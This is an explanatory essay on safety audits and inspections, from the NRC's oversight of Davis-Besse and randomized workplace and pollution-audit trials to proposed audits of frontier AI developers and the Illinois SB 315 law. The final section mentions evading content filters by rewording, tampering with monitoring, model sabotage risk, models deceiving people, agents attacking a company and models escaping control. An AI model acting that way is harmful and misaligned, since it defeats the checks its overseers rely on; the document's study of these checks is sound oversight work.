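The last review of Davis-Besse under an older NRC rating system covered the two years to January 1997 and rated the plant highly. Almost everyone the task force interviewed at the regional office considered it a good performer. Under the colour system, the plant had numerous green findings, none of them about the leak or the acid. One, in the NRC's *1Q/2000 Inspection Findings*, was that workers had drained 300 gallons of water into the wrong part of the plant during the 2000 shutdown. In the same shutdown, staff estimated that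 15 gallons of boric acid had come out through openings around the head and settled on its rim, but the NRC recorded no finding about it.

The leakage indicator was also green. It would have turned white at 0.5 gallons a minute, half the legal limit, and after May 1999 the plant was losing 0.1 to 0.3 gallons a minute. Even 0.2 gallons a minute is 288 gallons a day. Because a leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly could corrode the reactor head quickly, a green indicator was very weak evidence that the head was sound.

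The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits at the start of the 2000 shutdown but did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He remembered them as white crystals and trusted the plant's programme for controlling boric acid, which he had reviewed favourably the year before. In early 2001, an inspection team checked how well Davis-Besse corrected its problems. The team chose its sample from one-line summaries. The summary for this problem included "boric acid leakage from the weep holes" but not the amount or the colour, and the team did not select it. The inspectors could not have read all of the thousands of problem reports that a typical plant writes each year, but their colleagues at the regional office could have told them about the unexplained leak.

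The company's own quality auditors did worse. They praised engineers for their persistence in making sure the head was thoroughly cleaned, although a video made during the work shows large deposits still near the centre. The auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head, the cleaning or the video. Like the Boeing inspector who signed off the rivet repair, they could have checked the work itself.

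Because Davis-Besse had a good rating, the NRC inspected it less, and so had less chance of discovering that the rating was wrong. In 1999, when the filters were clogging most often, inspectors spent 1,422 hours on the plant, 44% below the regional average of 2,558 for sites with one reactor. For about a year it had only one resident inspector, because managers had sent staff to three other plants in the region that were in long shutdowns. This was a reasonable way to use scarce inspectors, but it reduced the checks on Davis-Besse when they were most needed.

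### Seven more weeks

In 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks around nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, whose reactors are the same make as Davis-Besse's. That August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown at the end of March, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant, but on 4 December the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February if it took extra precautions.

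Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) quotes an NRC official who pointed out that the December date was a request, not a legal requirement, but the NRC could have made it legally binding by issuing the order.

By then, all six of the other operating US reactors of this make had cracked nozzles. Someone who knew nothing else could have used Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a few cases, to put the chance of cracks at Davis-Besse at

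(6 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 87.5%.

The record of similar reactors was a much better guide to the nozzles than the plant's own rating.

FirstEnergy's case rested largely on a risk calculation. NRC staff told the task force that they had weighed the chance of a nozzle breaking during the extra seven weeks against the benefit of the precautions. A few disagreed because predictions of how fast cracks grow were so uncertain. A leak was already corroding the head, but nobody considered that possibility, so even a careful calculation would have left it out.

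The company also gave the NRC misleading evidence. It showed still pictures of nozzles that were free of deposits. It said that some acid remained on the head, but didn't say how much or what colour it was. The NRC could have asked to see the videos.

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency independently, reported on the decision in December 2002. According to ENR, a construction magazine, the report concluded that staff allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman rejected this conclusion on behalf of all five commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), he accepted part of one of the Inspector General's five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

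The NRC did not explain its analysis in the letter approving the delay, so the letter cannot settle the argument. But its staff had given detailed reasons for closing the plant in the draft order. A regulator that overrules its staff's draft should at least write down its reasons so that others can judge them.

The dispute over the delay can also distract from the larger failure to find the corrosion earlier. If the corrosion began around 1996, the plant ran with it for about six years, and the delay accounted for only seven weeks of that. An inspection in December would have found the cavity sooner, but a proper inspection of the reactor head in 2000 might have prevented most of the damage.

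### What the NRC changed

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. Several dealt with the failure to connect the warning signs. One was to write guidance on following up problems that persist for a long time without becoming a finding. Others were to have inspectors regularly examine vessel heads and boric acid programmes. The NRC had previously had an optional procedure for inspecting these programmes, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use. In February 2003 the NRC ordered plants with this general type of reactor to inspect their vessel heads, which it had previously only requested.

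The task force had also found that managers at Davis-Besse tolerated faulty equipment, put the schedule first and asked too few questions. These are problems of safety culture, the weight people in an organisation give to safety when it conflicts with other goals. In 2006 the NRC built safety culture into its oversight process. Inspectors now consider whether a weakness such as poor decision-making contributed to a finding, and the agency examines culture more closely at plants with serious problems.

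This helps the NRC see that different findings have a common cause, which the FAA failed to do at Boeing. It would have helped less at Davis-Besse, where there were no findings about the leak to connect. Inspectors also ask staff at well-rated plants whether they feel free to raise concerns, but the team that visited Davis-Besse in 2001 did this and came away with a good impression.

### Whether the ratings predict trouble

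Like Longford, Davis-Besse is a single case, so it cannot show whether plants with poor ratings are more dangerous on average. Outsiders cannot easily test INPO's grades because they are confidential. The insurer's use of the grades is mild evidence in their favour, since misleading grades would lead it to charge the wrong premiums.

The NRC's colours are easier to study, but no US power reactor has melted down since 1979, so researchers have to use less serious events. Plants with white or yellow results will probably have more findings the next year, partly because the NRC sends more inspectors to them. A fairer test would use events that come to light however many inspectors are present, such as emergency shutdowns. Even then, most plants are green most of the time, and the colours cannot be used to identify which green plants have a serious undetected problem like the one at Davis-Besse.

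The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient. An executive order of May 2025 went further and directed the agency to revise the reactor oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens, with final rules due by November 2026. Cutting inspections at green plants is the obvious way to save time, because so many plants are green. If the NRC does this, it could still choose a few green plants at random each year and send inspectors from another region to trace one long-running problem at each to its cause.

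## Whether audits reduce harm: what the studies measured

Regulators tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces, so inspected workplaces can have more injuries than uninspected ones even if inspections help. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. Researchers can avoid both problems if the regulator picks workplaces at random, because the inspected and uninspected workplaces will then be alike on average.

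Two workplace safety agencies in the United States have chosen some inspections at random, and a pollution regulator in India let economists randomise part of its audit system. Unlike IOSA, none of these programmes audited safety management systems, but they provide better evidence about whether outside checks reduce harm than comparisons of companies that chose to be audited.

### Two lotteries for workplace inspections

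From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared how injuries changed at 409 of these workplaces and at 409 that the agency had not inspected. They matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and part of the state, choosing the closest in size if there were several.

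Inspections reduced injuries by an estimated 9.4% and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections drove firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had not survived.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the injury result was statistically significant at the 5% level and the cost result at the 1% level. If the injury result did not also reach the 1% level, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is between zero and about 2%, and the upper end is about 17 to 19%. Inspections probably reduced injuries, but the reduction could have been very small or twice the estimate.

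In a review published under the study's title, the US Department of Labor classes the study as non-experimental, despite what the title suggests, and rates its evidence as moderate. The researchers knew which firms the agency had picked for inspection but not which others had been in the draw. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms that had been picked, so a few of the comparison firms may have been picked but not inspected. The department still has some confidence in the result, partly because injuries had followed similar trends in the inspected and comparison firms before the inspections.

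Each year, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. Each local office said how many workplaces on its list it could inspect, and a computer picked that number at random. Researchers could reconstruct this lottery, so Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, could compare the workplaces that were picked with those that were not. They had 16,141 cases from 2001 to 2010, where a case is one workplace on one year's list.

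Workplaces picked for inspection had about 3.5% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, counting the year they were picked and the next four. The standard error was 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 7%.

The effect of an actual inspection should be larger, because inspectors did not reach about 22% of the workplaces that the computer picked and later inspected 28% of those it had passed over. Averaged over the five years, the share already inspected was about 50 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second. A rough correction is therefore

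3.5% ÷ 0.50 = 7%.

The researchers' own estimate is 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, is more cautious. It reports a 3% reduction over four years (*p* = 0.07), using an analysis the researchers had specified in advance. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The foundation calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. This is fair, because small changes in the method can move the result across the usual 5% threshold.

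A small effect can still justify the expense. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the cost of a serious injury to everyone affected at about $53,500 in 2018 dollars. Even on the foundation's lower estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, the saving is

0.8 × $53,500 ≈ $43,000.

This leaves out what employers spent on correcting hazards, but that spending would have to be very high to cancel the benefit. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most, so the effect of an inspection depends a good deal on which workplaces OSHA chooses.

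Li and Singleton (2017) studied the same programme without using the lottery in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. OSHA gave priority to workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces just above the cutoff are probably much like those just below it, but OSHA was 23 percentage points more likely to inspect those above. By comparing workplaces on either side of the cutoff, Li and Singleton estimated that an inspection reduced injuries leading to time off, lighter duties or a transfer by about 20% in the following calendar year.

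They found no effect in later years or on the other injury rates they examined. This does not fit well with the California result, where the benefit lasted five years. Examining several outcomes over several years also makes it more likely that researchers will find at least one reduction by chance. I would put more weight on the lottery, which covers workplaces well above the cutoff as well as those near it.

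### What an inspector does that an auditor does not

OSHA inspectors arrive unannounced, walk through the workplace looking for hazards and discuss any violations with the managers. If they found violations, the agency issues a citation and usually a fine a few weeks later. For example, if an inspector sees a saw without a guard, the employer has to fit one or face a penalty.

An auditor of a safety management system usually comes by appointment and asks a more general question, such as whether the company has a good way of finding machines without guards. If the company does not, it may have to improve its process to keep its certificate. An unguarded saw then gets a guard only if someone uses the new process, notices the saw and has the authority to pay for the guard.

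A management-system audit could in principle do more good than an inspection, because a safety process that works will find hazards that an inspector would miss in a single visit. But the inspection trials did not test this, so the 9% drop in injuries from inspections is not evidence that audits would achieve the same.

The inspection visit itself may matter more than the legal penalty. Johnson and colleagues studied workplaces that were near OSHA's cutoffs for its inspection list but were never visited. Those just above a cutoff had been much more likely to be inspected than those just below, but had no fewer injuries afterwards. But this is weak evidence against deterrence, because managers could hardly respond to a risk they didn't know about. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and it changed the cutoffs most years. An airline, by contrast, knows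 when its IOSA audit will take place and can prepare for months.

The trials also measured everyday injuries, because these are common enough to count. Esso's record at Longford showed that a company can have very few such injuries and still be at risk of an explosion.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

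Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

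The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within two weeks.
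- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two sets of readings.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
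|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors passed many readings that should have failed, and they tended to report figures just inside the limit. For particles in chimney gas, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor who invents a reading has a reason to choose one that passes but isn't suspiciously low.

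The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 31. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants covered by the new rules, so the reduction did not come from attracting more honest auditors. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, but they had little reason to report it accurately under the old system.

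About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (95% interval 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

The way the regulator punished plants probably explains this. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for pollution up to one and a half times the limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe punishment. If the regulator had ignored all violations, the new system might have made reports honest without reducing pollution.

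The average reduction depends partly on a few plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was barely distinguishable from zero. They think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had polluted heavily before. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the cost excludes part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

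The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Auditors under the new system suddenly reported more pollution when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since unchecked auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. Random assignment alone could also have failed if the fee had not covered the cost of the tests.

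IATA has adopted only part of this, since it selects the auditors but the airline still pays for the audit. Re-checking is also harder in aviation, because deciding whether an airline has identified its main hazards takes more judgement than repeating a measurement at a chimney. IATA could still send a second team to repeat a random part of some audits, and ICAO could do the same to test its own scores.

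### Companies that volunteer

Companies often volunteer for audits of their safety management systems, which makes it hard to learn what the audits achieve. For example, OSHA reports that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise workplaces with good safety management, have injury rates far below the average for their industries. But Levine points out that a workplace must have a below-average rate to join and to stay in, so members would look safe even if the programme did nothing.

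This effect can be large. Suppose 100 equally dangerous firms each average four injuries a year, with totals that vary by chance. In a given year, about 43 of them will have three injuries or fewer, with an average of 2.2. If the programme admits only these firms, its members will have had 45% fewer injuries than the average firm in the industry.

The next year the 43 firms would average four injuries again. But the programme would then remove those with more injuries than the average and admit others that had just had a lucky year, so its record would stay good indefinitely.

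Comparing members before and after they joined does not solve the problem. If all 100 firms started with average injury rates and spent two years adopting the programme's methods, and the methods had no effect, some firms' rates would still fall by chance. Only those firms would qualify to join, so the methods would appear to have worked. A researcher would need to include the firms that adopted the methods but did not qualify.

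Comparisons between companies with and without a certified safety management system have the same problem, as do comparisons between airlines on and off the IOSA registry. The best comparison would be with companies that applied at the same time but had to wait, preferably with the order chosen at random.

### Injuries that nobody writes down

Researchers usually have to rely on injuries that companies report, and a check on safety can change the reporting as well as the safety. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records 70 of them. An inspector then gets it to fix some hazards and keep better records, so injuries fall to 91 and the factory records 85% of them. It now reports

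91 × 0.85 ≈ 77 injuries.

After an inspection, a factory could become 9% safer while its reported injuries rise by 10%, because it starts recording injuries more completely. Something similar happened in the late 1980s, when OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor records. According to Levine, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. His team measured injuries using workers' compensation claims in California because inspections do not change the incentives to file claims in the same way.

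A company can also look safer because its staff stop reporting injuries. An audit that rewards a low injury rate gives managers a reason to discourage reports, and employees have a reason to keep quiet if a report could cost their colleagues a bonus. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that when OSHA uses injury rates to choose which workplaces to inspect, it misses those that report inaccurately and those where dangerous conditions have not yet caused serious harm.

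The federal lottery study relied on injury reports from employers. To check whether this affected the result, Johnson and colleagues excluded every workplace that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping during the study. The estimated effect of being picked for inspection rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.0%. They also focused on injuries that caused time off, which are harder to hide than minor ones. These checks make it less likely that under-reporting produced the result, but they would not detect a workplace that started hiding injuries after an inspection without being caught.

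### Hospital audits

Outside auditors assess hospitals for accreditation. Hospitals also audit their own quality systems, often to prepare for the outside audits, and run clinical audits, in which doctors and nurses examine their own care. Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues (2021) reviewed 85 papers on such audits in *Understanding how and why audits work*. They wanted to explain when audits work, so they did not calculate an average effect on patients.

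They report that, with all these audits, hospitals often fail to carry out the improvements well enough to close the gap the audit revealed. Outside audits get staff interested in quality at first, but improvement levels off after a few years. People with experience of hospital audits who discussed the review's findings estimated that this happens after about three years.

There are at least two explanations for this. Staff may have learned to satisfy the auditors without changing anything important, in which case the hospital should change the audit or drop it. Or they may have fixed the easy problems first, in which case further gains would be slower and the audit might still be stopping old problems from returning. A hospital cannot tell which is true just by plotting its results over time. It could find out by suspending the audit in some randomly chosen departments and seeing whether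 their care got worse.

Hut-Mossel and colleagues also conclude that audits started by staff are more likely to bring lasting change. In one example, junior doctors checked the records of 100 discharged patients and found that only 55 recorded any contact with the patient's regular doctor. They challenged their colleagues to reach at least 80%. The doctors who found the problem could fix it themselves, without waiting for a manager to read a report. But doctors who volunteer to audit their own work are probably keener to improve it than most, so a hospital that ordered every department to do the same might see less improvement.

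### What companies change after an audit

When few companies have accidents, researchers can instead study what companies do in response to an audit. In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined the corrective actions that followed safety audits and found that most dealt with documents, while few changed physical hazards or the way people worked.

An auditor might find that a building site's register of ladder inspections lacks a signature, and close the finding once a supervisor signs it. The signature doesn't make the site any safer, and if nobody had inspected the ladders, it also makes the records wrong. A useful corrective action would begin with inspecting the ladders.

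A list of corrective actions that are mostly about paperwork does not by itself show that the auditors missed anything, because sites with sound ladders and untidy registers would produce the same kind of list. To find out, a company could have an experienced inspector walk round a random selection of recently audited sites. The number of hazards the inspector found would show whether the auditors were right to report mostly paperwork problems or had been checking the wrong things.

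In *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011) warn that auditing in Australian workplaces can become a ritual in which the company prepares documents, the auditor approves them, and a good score becomes the aim. This can happen without dishonesty, because a manager who expects the auditor to read documents will spend the week before the audit preparing them.

Organisations also adapt to auditors between visits. In *How deregulation can become overregulation* (2020), a study of Norwegian industries, Størkersen and colleagues describe companies that were free to design their own safety systems but filled them with detailed procedures, partly because these were easy to show to an auditor. Boeing's instruction on removing parts grew similarly, although the additions were responses to specific violations.

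These accounts explain well how an audit can go wrong, but they do not measure injuries. They show that much of the effort went into things that probably made little difference, but they cannot show that the audited companies would have been safer without audits.

### When a record is worth correcting

Organisations need records to learn from mistakes and hold people to account. The missing removal record for the Alaska Airlines door plug is a strong example. An auditor who found such records missing would have identified a serious hazard, even though the finding would have seemed to be only about paperwork.

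The removal record mattered because a mechanic would have read it and acted on it. In Gujarat, plants filed audit reports for years, but the regulator mostly skimmed them because it thought the readings were unreliable. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, but lost. When the researchers made the reports more accurate, this led the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution.

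An auditor can therefore ask who uses a record and what that person did differently because of it in the past year. A missing entry is urgent if a mechanic uses the record to decide whether a job is finished. But if nobody can name anyone who uses the record, the company should not count filling it in as a reduction in risk.

A company may still need to keep the form, because some records are useful only after something has gone wrong. At Davis-Besse, for example, investigators used old leak and maintenance records to trace the corrosion. But records kept for future investigators need to be accurate, and chasing missing signatures just before an audit is a poor way to ensure that.

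Companies could also use re-checks like those in Gujarat. A few months after closing its audit findings, a company could choose a fifth of them at random and send someone who had not worked on them to look at the equipment or watch the job. The company would then know how many of those corrections had lasted and how many had changed only a document. It can't learn this from the number of findings or how quickly they were closed.

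## What an audit of an AI developer checks, and what the law requires

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers of frontier (most capable) AI models to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will mainly check whether each company follows its own safety framework, a policy the company writes and publishes that states which dangers it tests its models for and what safeguards it applies at each level of danger. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues, who proposed a method for checking whether companies follow their frameworks.

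### Behaviour, compliance and adequacy

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. If a model does too well, the company must add a filter and may not release the model until the filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests. An auditor could check three things:

- **The model's behaviour.** The auditor sends the model dangerous requests and counts how many it answers.
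- **Compliance with the framework.** The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests, recorded the results honestly and held back the release until the filter passed.
- **The adequacy of the framework.** The auditor asks whether a 95% filter is good enough, and whether the framework leaves out any serious danger.

Suppose the filter blocks 96% of dangerous requests, so the company has complied. If someone rewords a request 100 times, and each attempt has an independent 4% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

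1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Real attempts are not independent. A filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones, but a determined person can learn from each failure. An auditor who checked only compliance would pass this company, just as an airline can pass an audit even if the procedures it is checked against omit a hazard.

Homewood and colleagues deal only with compliance. Outsiders can read and criticise a published framework but cannot see whether the company follows it, so a reviewer with inside access can add a lot by checking compliance. Judging whether the framework is adequate is harder because the reviewer also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

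### How a compliance review would work

No existing type of firm has all the skills needed. The four largest accounting firms know how to review compliance and protect secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, have that experience but are small and have never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two, with the accounting firm in charge. (METR employs one of the paper's authors.)

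They sort the reviewer's evidence into four tiers. The last column applies them to the biological weapons filter.

| Evidence | Examples | What the reviewer could learn about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, published reports | Who must approve a release |
| Procedural | Process documents, approval emails, internal reports | Whether that person approved this release, and when |
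| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, walking through a task | Whether the testers had time to finish |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the filter was switched on and how much it blocked |

The later tiers are more informative but expose more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which someone from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's customer data. Companies can reduce this risk by having reviewers read sensitive documents on site and by logging which files they open.

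Some commitments are too vague to check. In its framework, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so it would comply whether or not it sought that input. Homewood and colleagues recommend turning such statements into conditions that trigger a definite action.

A company can also turn each commitment into controls, which are specific measures a reviewer can test. For example, a company that commits to keeping its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release might name two people to monitor it and review the possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. Controls make compliance much easier to judge, but writing them gives the company another chance to set itself an easy standard.

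Employees may also withhold information from auditors. Some fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement, and some stand to gain financially if a model is released on time. Private interviews and whistleblower protections should help.

The company then has to decide how much to publish and whether a bad result will delay a release. In the paper's least demanding version of a review, an accounting firm reads the structural documents at a time the company chooses. The company announces that the review took place but need not publish the result or delay a release. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage at least this in a first review. Such a review might help a company get started, but it would give outsiders almost no evidence of compliance.

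Their most demanding version uses all four tiers every year. The company publishes a summary, gives governments and major customers a fuller report, and holds back certain activities until it complies in key areas. Annual reviews share a drawback with IOSA audits, because staff can behave better when they know one is coming. Homewood and colleagues point out that this becomes an advantage if the review instead coincides with a major release.

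### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover behaviour, compliance and adequacy together. It defines four levels of assurance so that readers can distinguish a three-week test of one model from a long investigation of a whole company.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
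|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; determined concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
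| 3. High | Several years | Every model's inner workings, all training data, any decision or process | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 2 to 4 assume that companies and funders invest in the necessary methods. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They very tentatively put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4.

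At level 1 the auditor mostly accepts what the company says without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

An auditor can also assess a model correctly but misjudge the company. The auditor may test the public product while employees use a version with fewer restrictions. The company may relax a filter the week after the audit. Combining two safe components may create a danger, such as when a model gains access to a tool that can act on its answers. Thieves may be able to copy the model from a research computer and run it without filters, even if the public service is well protected. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the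 whole company, and audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change.

### What outside assessors do in practice

In December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on what they tend to do, such as deceive people. Few assessments examined a company's risk management or safety culture. Developers took part voluntarily and under confidential contracts, so they could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether the results were published.

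There were exceptions. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work before it released its gpt-oss models. These reviewers examined a company's reasoning as well as its model's answers, but each review covered only one document or release.

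In August 2026, METR also published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July. Such an investigation can examine a known incident in depth, but it does not check the developer's whole safety framework.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see ordinary work all year, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. But the pledges are voluntary, and the companies can withdraw them. How much the evaluators learn will depend on what they are allowed to see, whom they can tell, and whether the company can remove them.

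### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to undergo audits.

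The act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and modify. The audit duty applies to frontier developers if they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The act covers catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

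The auditor must check whether the company complies with Section 10 of the act, which requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company sets the thresholds itself, and the act does not require the auditor to judge whether they are strict enough, so this is mainly a compliance audit.

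The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail in the report, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. Section 10 bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company claims that its filter blocks 96% of dangerous requests, the auditor therefore has a reason to test the filter.

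Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the compulsory audit does not cover this duty. An auditor could find that a developer has a good written process for responding to incidents without checking whether it reported the last one.

The auditor must have proven competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the amount can't depend on the result. Section 10 lets the company choose its auditor and doesn't limit how many years in a row an auditor can serve.

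The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for secrets such as how to defeat a filter, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare what two departments said.

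The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An airline has to publish far less after an IOSA audit. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, but Section 10 does not entitle them to the full report. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

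The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, the larger amount is

$3 million ÷ $500 million = 0.6% of a year's revenue.

A level 2 audit could cost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, so a company might save money at first by skipping its audit, though the missing report would be obvious. A superficial audit would be harder to detect. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but it does not specify a level of assurance, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for assessing frontier AI as still nascent.

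### California, New York and Europe

Other governments have so far relied mostly on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) cites California's and New York's laws and parts of the EU AI Act as examples.

| Law | Dates | Position on audits |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Passed in 2025 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework, but need no audit |
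| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The state will designate qualified auditors, but nobody has to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | Became law 9 September 2026; registry due by 1 January 2029 | From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No duty comparable to the Illinois audit |
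| EU AI Act | In force | The relevant parts generally rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures |

The American laws are otherwise similar. Illinois's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The date for New York comes from the legal news site Mondaq. Brundage and colleagues find that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a wider range of harm. It fully includes misuse and unintended behaviour, which SB 53 and RAISE include only in part, and partly covers problems such as emotional dependence on AI, which the two state laws leave out.

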